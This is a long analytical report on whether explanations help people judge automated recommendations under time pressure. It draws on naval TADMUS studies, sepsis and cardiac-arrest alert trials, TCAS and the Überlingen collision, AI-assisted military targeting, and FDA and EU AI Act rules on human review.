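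The number of contacts that teams warned or targeted with radar didn't change either. Some of the naval experts who advised the researchers argued that this was a poor measure, because a commander who understands the situation well may choose not to provoke an aircraft. If so, the number can't show whether the prototype made teams more cautious.

The experiment couldn't show how much the explanation itself helped, because the prototype changed the layout, graphics, reminders and evidence all at once. The researchers didn't have the resources to test the modules separately, and no team saw the system's threat assessment without the reasons for it. The benefit could have come entirely from the track history and the response manager.

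### What officers looked at when they were busy

Observers checked each officer once a minute and found them attending to the prototype in 66% of the checks. Both officers mostly used the top half of the screen. They said the basis for assessment helped substantially when data conflicted and they had time to read it. They found the mainly textual modules harder to use than the graphical ones.

The comparison to normal values fared worst. It was quick to scan and matched the way officers were supposed to think, but they didn't like it or use it as intended, and the designers dropped it from the next version.

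In *Eye Tracking in Tactical Decision Making Environments*, Morrison, Marshall and colleagues (1997) measured attention more precisely by having seven officers wear eye trackers during one quiet scenario and one busy one. The officers looked at the prototype about 5.5 times a minute in both. Their looks were somewhat longer in the busy scenario but still averaged no more than about three seconds. Officers also differed more from one another when they were busy.

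In a three-second look, an officer could read about 12 words of ordinary text. That is long enough to take in an arrow showing that an aircraft was climbing, but a 50-word rationale would take four or five looks, and the officer would have to find their place again each time.

The researchers also had detailed results from one tactical action officer, who answered six types of question about still images of the display. Each type came up five times, each time with a different contact.

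| Module | Times consulted when asked what priority to give a contact | Times consulted when asked "Why might you be wrong?" |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Basis for assessment | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Comparison to normal values | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Response manager | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

This officer looked at the evidence for and against the assessment every time somebody asked for a reason to doubt it, but only one time in five when setting a priority. Officers constantly set priorities in a busy scenario, and a wrong priority can lead to a wrong attack. One person looking at still images can't show what officers in general do, but the result suggests that a display may need to prompt people to look at the counter-evidence as well as provide it.

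When asked why the assessment might be wrong, the officer also searched nearly the whole screen, including modules that experts hadn't expected to be relevant. Morrison and colleagues concluded that the display could better support this kind of thinking, and suggested grouping the relevant information so an officer could find it in a few quick looks.

A later version still had problems. Schmorrow's (1998) *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress decision support system* found that it missed its targets for task completion (90% success) and ease of use. It met its target for user satisfaction, and every participant said they enjoyed working with it.

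### The display combined with training

The programme's last experiment tested the display and training together. *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision Efficiency* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002) reports on 96 naval officers, with an average of 9.6 years' service, in 16 teams of six. Eight teams used the ordinary simulator. In the other eight, the two commanding roles had the TADMUS display, and the whole team received training in decision-making and teamwork. All the teams then played four 30-minute scenarios.

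The researchers combined performance and workload into one efficiency score:

*E* = (*z*ₚ − *z*ᵥ) / √2

Here *z*ₚ is the team's performance and *z*ᵥ is an officer's reported workload, each measured in standard deviations from the average. An officer whose team performs half a standard deviation above average and whose workload is half a standard deviation below scores 0.71. An officer in an average team with the same light workload scores 0.35, so a positive score doesn't necessarily mean better decisions.

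Officers in the commanding roles scored 0.20 on average with the display and training, and −0.32 without them. Officers in the supporting roles, who had the training but not the display, did not show this benefit. This suggests that the display helped, although the commanding officers may also have gained more from the training.

The benefit came mostly from correct actions taken late (efficiency of 0.14 and −0.18 in the two groups), which is less encouraging for urgent decisions. Efficiency for actions taken on time was nearly the same in both groups (0.01 and −0.05). Johnston and colleagues think that the teams with the display and training did better because they worked more deliberately. Working that way helps only if a late action is still effective, which the response manager's bars were supposed to show.

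The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers couldn't assign teams at random. They also split each team into a commanding half and a supporting half and analysed the 16 teams as 32 units, although both halves shared a performance score. No group had the display without the training. Johnston, Paris and Smith report in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that five teams had used it that way in 1998, but mainly to refine the procedure.

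The training plan included two and a half hours on decision-making, half an hour on teamwork and two and a half hours of practice scenarios, plus a 45-minute tutorial on the display for the two officers who would use it. During practice, teams could replay a scenario and pause it at the hardest moment. One such moment comes when an aircraft is close enough to fire but still in its own country's airspace, where the rules don't yet allow a warning. Officers who had worked through that problem beforehand would need less explanation when it came up again.

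### Three levels of transparency

TADMUS tested a whole display against its absence. Later military research asked how much a system should reveal about itself. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of transparency based on situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The model has three levels:

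- Level 1 shows what the system is doing or proposes to do.
- Level 2 adds why, including the constraints it has taken into account.
- Level 3 adds what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is.

For the injured girl, level 1 would be "transfuse". Level 2 would add the blood-pressure reading of 68, and level 3 might add the expected effect of the blood and the chance that she doesn't need it.

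Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles, and for each mission a simulated agent offered a preferred plan and a second choice. Everyone completed eight missions at level 1, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels. Level 1 gave the plan without the reasons for it, so it was roughly a no-explanation condition.

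In three of every eight missions, the agent's preferred plan was wrong because it didn't account for outside information, such as the commander's intentions or a new intelligence report. Participants had to notice that the agent had left something out.

People chose better plans as the agent became more transparent, and they didn't take longer to respond. Neither their own ratings nor objective measures showed a heavier workload. They also trusted the agent more and found it easier to use. This is among the better evidence that giving reasons can help people judge a recommendation without slowing them down.

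The result has limits. The participants received the outside information as part of the task, so they didn't have to think of looking for it. Each level also included the ones below it, so the experiment can't show whether the third level would have worked without the second. Participants chose their own pace, so the unchanged response time doesn't show what happens when a deadline is too short to read everything.

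### Thousands of battle plans in an hour

People in both of those programmes had only a few assessments or plans to judge, but recent systems can produce far more. In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which software from several companies proposed responses to simulated battle problems.

*How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) describes an experiment in which two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour and ranked them by the situation and the commander's intent. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the project, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions.

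In another test, American, Canadian and British personnel competed against the software.

| Result | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce plans | 19 minutes on average | 90% faster |
| Plans rated viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% |

The software was much faster, but the reported figures differ. A 90% reduction would cut 19 minutes to about two, while a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks gives the software's time as less than a minute.

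The commentary qualifies the 97% figure, which came from one company's tool after that company had cleaned up the spreadsheets, standardized the data and translated the written material for the software. The experiment was also a two-week sprint, not a full deployment. One operator described the output as an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. Those planners caught hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of the options unworkable.

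"Viable" is also a modest standard, meaning roughly that a plan could work with the available fuel and forces. Viable plans may differ greatly in risk, and some may be aimed at the wrong target.

### How many reasons a commander could read

An airman who took part in a DASH experiment on choosing weapons for a target told the Air Force that the AI gave the reasoning behind its ranking in most cases. Neither Collins nor War on the Rocks describes a comparison between people who saw these reasons and people who didn't, or reports whether the reasons helped anyone reject a bad plan.

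The pace alone makes that doubtful. Six thousand solutions in an hour is one every 0.6 seconds, enough time for a person to read two words at normal speed.

Suppose each solution came with a 50-word rationale, which takes nearly 13 seconds to read. With 20 problems in the hour, an officer would have three minutes for each. That is enough time to read 14 of a problem's 300 rationales, but not to check any of them. Reading all 6,000 would take 21 hours.

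A commander given 300 ranked plans would read the first few and rely on the ranking for the rest. The ranking is then the recommendation that most needs explaining, and a reason for choosing plan 1 doesn't show why plan 40 is worse. Three plans that differ in an important way, presented with the assumption that separates them, might help the commander more than the other 297.

The reported error rates aren't enough to judge how dangerous this is. If 97% of the 6,000 solutions were viable, 180 were not, though the two figures may come from different experiments. The danger depends partly on where the bad solutions were ranked, because few people would see those at the bottom of the list, but someone would have to catch any at the top. The published figures compare people working alone with software working alone, so they don't show how often people using the software would notice a bad plan.

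Ohlund said that nobody observed any hallucinations (invented facts) in the experiments, and participants reported more confidence in AI afterwards. Greater confidence is reasonable after seeing software perform well on prepared data. According to a War on the Rocks commentary, that confidence could be harmful when an enemy supplies false signals or decoys, and the problem will probably get harder as models improve, because persuasive reasoning in a more coherent plan can make a weak assumption harder to notice.

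### From fixed displays to written rationales

TADMUS had advantages that a language model's written rationale would usually lack. Its users were trained officers with years of experience who knew the rules of engagement and had responses ready for most of what they saw. When choosing an action, they recognised a suitable tactic 94% of the time. A short cue was often enough because they already knew what it meant.

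The display also kept each kind of information in the same place, so an officer could find the evidence against an assessment in a three-second look. A free-text rationale might give that evidence in the second sentence for one case, in the last sentence for the next, and not at all for a third, so people can't be trained where to look for it.

A developer could require a language model to fill in fixed headings instead of writing a paragraph. For the injured girl, the display might read:

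- **For bleeding:** pressure 68, pulse 140, abdomen tender
- **Against:** alert and talking, pressure 102 in the ambulance
- **Assumes:** the cuff is the right size

The last line would send the physician directly to the mistake, and she could read the whole display in about six seconds. Like the officer's list, it would also give her something to do next.

But that line would appear only if somebody had thought of it beforehand or the model produced it for this case. The TADMUS designers could work out the assumptions in advance because the module had only three possible readings and a known set of measurements. Hospital staff could do the same for blood pressure, since a badly fitting cuff is a familiar source of error. A model asked to list every assumption behind a transfusion could produce dozens, and the physician would again have to search a long text.

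TADMUS and DASH also gave their systems unusually clean inputs. The naval prototype took its data directly from the program that generated the scenario, whereas at sea it would have depended on the ship's sensors. The officers faced ambiguous aircraft, but the experiments didn't test whether the display would help them discover that a measurement on the screen was wrong.

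## Systems in use: hospitals, cockpits and military targeting

People in a simulator know that no real ship or patient is in danger. At work, a mistake can kill someone, and a person may see a system's advice hundreds of times while busy with other things. Field studies can show whether people still respond to a system after months of use, how fast they respond, and whether they read the reasons it gives when no researcher is asking them to.

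Studies of systems in use can rarely isolate the effect of giving reasons for a recommendation. A hospital usually introduces an alert together with staff training and a new display, so an improvement could come from any of these. Randomised trials of alerts in Thailand, Denmark and Sweden compared an alert with no alert, so they did not test whether adding reasons to an alert made a difference. It can also be hard to tell whether advice was right, because nobody knows what would have happened if the patient had been treated differently.

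### Sepsis alerts and their starred reasons

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), one of the best documented sepsis alerts, to help hospital staff spot the condition early. When TREWS raises an alert, a physician should confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives.

The alert page lists the measurements the model used and puts a star beside the most important ones. To choose them, the software replaces each measurement with the population average and calculates how much the estimated risk changes. Suppose a patient's estimated risk is 60%. If replacing the blood pressure lowers the estimate to 35%, and replacing the temperature lowers it only to 57%, the blood pressure gets a star and the temperature probably doesn't.

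For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses in 2018 and 2019. All had used TREWS for at least six months at an American community hospital. Some of the researchers had helped develop the system. Clinicians were too busy to explore features such as the stars, and they didn't think that understanding the system's logic in an individual case would change their decision. Some wrongly believed that it only checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds.

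Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts, and staff still entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. Henry and colleagues report that users of most other systems respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts, unless the hospital assigns dedicated staff to the job.

Clinicians checked the alerts by looking at the patient. After feedback from physicians, the developers had delayed each alert until the record showed a sign of organ dysfunction, so that clinicians would have something to find at the bedside. This makes the alerts easier to verify, but they come later. One emergency physician said the system can't help with what it can't detect.

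Staff confirmed sepsis for 38% of the alerts they evaluated and did not confirm it for the remaining 17,000 or so, which means they weren't accepting every alert. But the confirmations don't measure how many of the accepted alerts were right, because the physicians had already seen the system's opinion.

*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours. The study didn't randomise how quickly staff responded, and they may respond faster on a quiet ward, where patients also get better care. The result also doesn't show whether the stars mattered.

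A widely used competitor, the Epic Sepsis Model, has a much worse record. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a test on 38,455 hospital stays in which a widely used commercial model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. A nurse whose alerts are right 12% of the time must check about eight patients to find one with sepsis, but fewer than three if 38% are right. That difference could explain much of the gap in response rates, even if both systems explained their alerts in the same way.

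The Epic model also seems to have relied on what clinicians already suspected. It reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases when it could use all the data, but in only 53% when limited to data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A faithful rationale might have exposed this. If a physician can see that an alert is based mainly on her own test order, she knows it adds little to her suspicion. A rationale that cited only fever and a fast pulse would make the alert look like independent confirmation.

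A trial at one hospital in Thailand randomised clusters of patients to a machine-learning alert or usual care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment. The figures cover only patients who had sepsis, so they don't show how many others received unnecessary antibiotics.

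### Cardiac-arrest alerts to emergency dispatchers

An emergency dispatcher has less time than a ward physician. If a caller is describing a cardiac arrest, the dispatcher must quickly recognise it and tell the caller to start chest compressions, because every minute of delay harms the patient.

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a model on live emergency calls in Copenhagen in 2018 and 2019. Every second, the model recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from what the caller and dispatcher had said so far. When the probability passed a threshold, the computer randomly either showed the dispatcher a conspicuous alert, with no reasons given, or hid it.

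The researchers compared 654 calls in which the model had correctly suspected an arrest. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they didn't, a difference that chance could explain (*p* = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest in both groups. The alert typically appeared about 20 seconds before they did so. Following it immediately would have saved that time and caught the 22 arrests that dispatchers missed with the alert on their screens.

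Dispatchers had good reason to be sceptical, though, because they also saw false alarms, which the main comparison left out. Of the 2,581 calls in the alert group, 2,122 (82%) were false alarms. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that obeying every alert in both groups would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full cardiac-arrest response, or about 28 for each extra arrest caught. A city might accept that trade, since untreated cardiac arrest is usually fatal, but a dispatcher who ignored an alert wasn't necessarily being careless.

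Nobody has tested why the dispatchers didn't follow the alerts. In *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, Hildt (2025) thinks the lack of explanations could have played an essential role, because the dispatchers couldn't tell whether an alert was right. She also mentions the false alarms and poor training. Blomberg and colleagues say they should have trained the dispatchers more.

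The trial didn't test alerts that gave a reason, but a short one might have helped, because the dispatcher could check it by asking the caller. If the alert had quoted the caller's words "he's sort of snoring", the dispatcher could have asked at once whether the man was breathing normally. With four false alarms for every real arrest, a reason would be at least as useful for dismissing alerts quickly as for acting on them.

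### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

Dispatchers followed a different system much more often. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), two Swedish dispatch centres tested a tool for deciding which of several fairly low-priority patients should get the next free ambulance. The dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button, and in a randomly chosen share of cases the tool marked the patient with the highest estimated risk. The mark was red when the model's confidence was high and orange when it was lower. Dispatchers could click on the mark for more information, and then discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls.

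The trial covered 1,245 decisions between 2021 and 2024 about which patient to send an ambulance to. A choice counted as correct if the ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs later proved most worrying.

| Result | Mark shown | Mark hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance sent to the model's choice | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Correct choice | 68.3% | 62.5% |
| Median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance | 96 seconds | 202 seconds |

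The mark changed about 27 decisions in every 100 and produced about six more correct ones. This benefit is uncertain (*p* = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random seed they used to fill in missing data could make it non-significant. They hadn't planned to analyse the time saved. Some dispatchers may have repeated the procedure when the computer hid the mark, which would explain why the groups were unequal.

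The colour showing the model's confidence made almost no difference to whether the Swedish dispatchers followed its recommendations. They followed 81.7% of the confident recommendations and 80.3% of the less confident ones, although the model was right 78.5% of the time when it was confident and 67.4% when it was less confident. The dispatchers either didn't notice the colour or didn't know how much weight to give it. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have been right 72.2% of the time, so their refusals made the results slightly worse on average. In the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, by contrast, people with a confidence label and extra time caught more errors.

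The paper doesn't report how often dispatchers opened the extra information, which was available to everyone who saw the mark. But together the two trials suggest that an explanation isn't the main reason people follow advice. The Swedish dispatchers asked for the advice when they needed it, it was usually right, and following it did little harm when it was wrong. In Copenhagen, the alert interrupted a call and was usually wrong.

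Evidence in this area is still thin. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) found 18 studies published since 2021, of which only two were randomised trials. They judged one trial to have a high risk of bias and had some concerns about the other.

### What intensive-care staff want from an explanation

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews conducted in 2024 with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units. None had used AI-based decision support at work, so they were describing what they expected to want. They looked at a prototype that warned of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead and listed three main factors behind the warning.

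Participants thought that junior staff would need explanations most, because they are still learning to interpret a patient's condition. Senior staff would mainly want one when the system's output conflicted with their own judgment or included something new. Explanations also seemed more useful for a difficult diagnosis than for a routine matter such as allocating a bed. Participants expected to need them less as they gained experience with a system and learned how often it was right.

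They wanted short, optional explanations with simple graphics and some indication of how sure the system was. Ten of the 14 asked for information they could act on, such as how a patient's breathing rate had changed over several hours. A long hospital stay also raises a patient's risk, but staff already know that and can't do anything about it.

Twelve participants said they would trust a system more when it agreed with their thinking, but it would also agree with them if it made the same mistake they did.

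The researchers also showed participants two explanations of the same warning, which came from different methods and cited different factors. Most weren't troubled by the disagreement as long as the warning was right. Every warning in the exercise was right, but participants would not know that at the bedside. If two methods disagree about why a system raised an alert, at least one of them may be unfaithful to how the system reached it.

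One senior doctor was willing to let such a system list the patients to see first, but not choose drugs or doses. Mistakes in the order of patients may be easy to correct, but a wrong dose can do harm immediately.

### An instruction without a reason: TCAS

Airline pilots follow recommendations from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) within seconds, without a written or spoken reason. TCAS works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude, and calculates their distance from how long the reply takes. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the approximate time until the aircraft meet. Two jets that are 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 40 seconds.

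At cruising altitude, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) first announces "Traffic, traffic", up to about 48 seconds before another aircraft would be closest. If the danger remains with about 35 seconds left, it announces an instruction such as "Climb, climb", and a cockpit instrument shows how fast to climb. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs and the other descends. TCAS is designed on the assumption that pilots start to respond within five seconds.

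The pilots can see the other aircraft's position and relative altitude on a display, but TCAS does not explain why it chose a climb over a descent. Instead, engineers tested its rules on huge numbers of simulated encounters before regulators approved it, and pilots practise responding to its instructions.

Even a short instruction has to be clear. An earlier version of TCAS announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" when pilots needed to reduce their rate of climb or descent, and some increased it instead. The designers later replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off".

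### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on a collision course at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly because of crossing traffic. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

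The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions, then repeated his instruction to descend and told the crew the wrong direction in which to look for the other aircraft. The Tupolev kept descending, and so did the Boeing, whose crew was obeying TCAS. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after TCAS issued its instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

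The controller's wrong instruction came with a reason, "crossing traffic", but the correct instruction to climb came with none. The reason was true, but it supported climbing equally well. "Climb: the other aircraft is descending" would have been more useful, because it takes less than two seconds to read and shows why the controller's instruction was dangerous.

The German investigators, who reported in 2004, blamed the controller's late reaction and the crew's decision to keep descending against the TCAS instruction. They also found that the international rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual described obeying controllers as the most important way to avoid a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. Under international rules, pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction even when a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger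 the aircraft. Pilots therefore know in advance which instruction to follow and don't have to compare the reasons for each in the half minute before a possible collision.

### When earlier trust can replace an explanation

TCAS can give instructions without explaining them because it has one narrow task and pilots can rarely find a better answer in the time they have. Following a false alarm normally means a small change in altitude. The manoeuvre also depends on both crews obeying, so a pilot who stops to evaluate the instruction can endanger both aircraft.

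The clinicians who used TREWS also relied on trust they had built earlier from experience, colleagues' opinions and published tests. But that trust only had to be strong enough to send them to the bedside, and if an alert was wrong, they lost a few minutes. A display that recommends a transfusion needs stronger grounds for trust, because acting on it without checking could harm the girl.

Past accuracy also can't show whether the current inputs are correct. TCAS could give bad advice if an aircraft's transponder reported the wrong altitude, as the transfusion display does because of the cuff. The physician can check the cuff, but an explanation would add little for the pilot, who usually has no way to notice the wrong altitude.

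A system can also get worse after people have learned to rely on it. Spangler and colleagues monitored their model throughout the Swedish trial and retrained it twice, once because they suspected its accuracy was falling. Someone has to monitor a system in use and tell users the results, or they may keep trusting it based on how well it used to work.

### Maven and the war with Iran

Military targeting has few of the features that let TCAS work without giving reasons. Situations vary widely, an enemy may try to mislead the system, and nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building. A person reviewing a target may also have, or be able to find, information that the software lacks.

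The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. A commentary in War on the Rocks says that the Maven Smart System helped to generate and prioritize targets during the war. Palantir built Maven, which used Anthropic's language model Claude. The commentary adds that a widely cited pace of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each targeting decision.

That figure comes from dividing the elapsed time by the number of targets, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each one. If 20 teams had worked in parallel, each would have had nearly 29 minutes per target, and staff may have reviewed many targets before the war began. One person may also have had much less than 86 seconds for a particular step. The pace was high, but the figure doesn't establish whether reviewers had enough time to catch a mistake.

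On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times. American military investigators said US forces had probably carried out the strike, but the Pentagon has not released their findings. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, but no published evidence establishes that it did.

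The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that the school had been inside the compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. If old information led to the strike, which is also unproven, a rationale based on that information could have looked reasonable. The date of the newest image, or a warning that nobody had recently checked how the building was used, would have been more useful to a reviewer than a fluent argument.

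| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| US forces struck the school | US investigators thought it likely; their findings remain unreleased |
| Maven helped to generate and rank targets in the war | Reported in the War on the Rocks commentary |
| AI identified the school as a target | Members of Congress asked about it; no published evidence shows it |
| Reviewers had 86 seconds per target | A calculation from the reported number of strikes |
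| Reviewers saw reasons for each target and had time to check them | No public data |

### The Agent Network and the case for speed

The Pentagon argues that slow decisions are dangerous too. At the launch of its January 2026 AI strategy, Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). A commander who waits may miss a target or leave soldiers exposed to attack.

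The Pentagon launched the Agent Network, one of the seven projects, on 25 June 2026. It uses AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, to scan intelligence continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026). The first uses include predictive targeting. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised that the network would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision" (MeriTalk, *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*).

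The "seconds" refer to how fast the software produces options, not how long a commander has to consider them. Faster software could give people more time to check the options if commanders kept their old deadlines. If commanders instead use it to make more decisions, as the Air Force's DASH experiments suggest they could, each decision may get less attention. The Pentagon announced the project before testing, and the announcement did not describe what reasons would accompany each option.

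### Approval and control

Witnesses at a congressional hearing held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026 challenged the promise that people will exercise judgment over machine recommendations. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". In her view, the person pressing it often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. She also doubted that someone supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation fast enough to stop it.

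This testimony is not experimental evidence, but it fits what researchers have found elsewhere. A record of approvals doesn't show whether a person checked every target or none. A record of refusals would be more useful, especially if it showed how often people refused targets that later proved to be wrong. Mysyshyn wanted the military to test systems under realistic time pressure and check whether operators can interrupt them.

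The commission opened with a case from Iraq in 2004, when two young men fired a machine gun from a car near an American patrol. The squad leader, Nick Ellison, saw panic in one man's face and told his soldiers not to shoot. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A system that had detected only the gunfire could have given an accurate reason to attack, but Ellison needed other evidence, the man's expression, to see why attacking would be wrong.

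Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, one of the witnesses, did not treat AI as the main problem. He said that it can also help verify intelligence and detect changes in images, which might expose outdated information about a building. The War on the Rocks commentary suggests adding a second AI that continually generates arguments against proposed targets. These would resemble the counter-evidence on the Navy's TADMUS display, but someone would still have to read them, and the commentary concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves.

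Public evidence doesn't yet show how well any of this works. Feldstein asked whether the Pentagon is even checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. That would help investigators find the relevant cases, but they would also need to know what the reviewer saw on the screen, for how long, and whether the reviewer opened the evidence behind it.

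## What regulators assume about explanation and time

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempts some medical software from regulation as a medical device, but only if its developers intend a health professional to independently review the basis of its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this exemption.

### The American exemption for software that professionals can review

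The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria for the exemption. Software has to meet all of them:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors and laboratory tests, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or published treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
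4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The guidance isn't legally binding, but it tells developers which products the agency intends to regulate.

In 2022, the FDA held that software could meet the third criterion only if it was not for time-critical decisions, according to *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, a summary by the consultancy Hardian Health. In January 2026, the agency dropped that condition and addressed urgency under the fourth criterion instead. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision now fails the fourth criterion because the professional is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis of the recommendation".

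The FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions stayed the same, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington. But the agency now justifies it with a claim that experiments can test: automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, increases in urgent situations because "there is not sufficient time for the user to adequately consider other information".

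A program that lists treatments for kidney failure can be exempt only if it identifies the guidelines it uses, shows how the patient meets their criteria and reports any missing data, and if the doctor has time to understand the guidelines. By contrast, a program that analyses a patient's information and raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision. The display that recommends a transfusion for the injured girl would probably be a device for similar reasons.

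As Covington points out, the FDA has not defined "time-critical", and the agency's examples include decisions that allow much more than a few minutes. The FDA doesn't intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from a few familiar measurements, unless it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. A physician might still have an hour to examine that 24-hour prediction.

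A developer can still sell software that counts as a device, but must meet the FDA's requirements, which may include clearance or approval before sale. The agency therefore examines the software in advance when the physician won't have time to, much as regulators approved the collision-avoidance system TCAS before pilots had to obey it. Advance review can show how often a transfusion display is right, but not whether the cuff fits this girl's arm.

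### What the FDA expects professionals to see

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, its inputs, and how they built and tested the algorithm. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values. The most important information should come first, with further detail available if needed.

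The girl's physician would benefit most from the warning about unexpected values, because it would give her a reason to repeat the blood-pressure reading. She would have little use for a description of how the algorithm was developed, and few of the physicians surveyed for the trauma display wanted one.

Software isn't guaranteed an exemption just because the doctor has enough time. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a routine mammogram, and the doctor has time to assess them. The software is still a device because the developer hasn't properly disclosed its inputs, the details of its training data, or the main variables behind each recommendation.

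However, the exemption depends on what the developer intends the software to let professionals do. The FDA says developers may need to run usability tests "in some cases". So a product could qualify even if nobody had measured how often its users caught wrong recommendations.

### Three duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make them understandable and open to human control. These systems include software that sets priorities for ambulances or triages emergency patients, and AI in some regulated products. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes.

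Article 13 concerns the organisations that use a system, which the Act calls deployers. Developers must make the system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (DATUREX, *Art. 13 AI Act*). Developers must also provide instructions covering the system's accuracy, its limits and the human oversight it needs. A hospital can study these instructions before anyone uses the system on a patient.

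The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to enable the people who oversee the system while it is running to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Developers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names, though this is a weaker standard than enabling them to resist it.

Article 14 doesn't explicitly require that overseers have enough time. Developers can build safeguards into a system or specify measures for the deployer, so they could tell a dispatch centre how long a proper check takes. But the centre decides how many calls each dispatcher handles, and on a busy night dispatchers may not have time to use a display that works well when it's quiet.

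The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This is the only part of the article that makes a check compulsory. EU or national law can waive the requirement for police and border control if two checks would be disproportionate.

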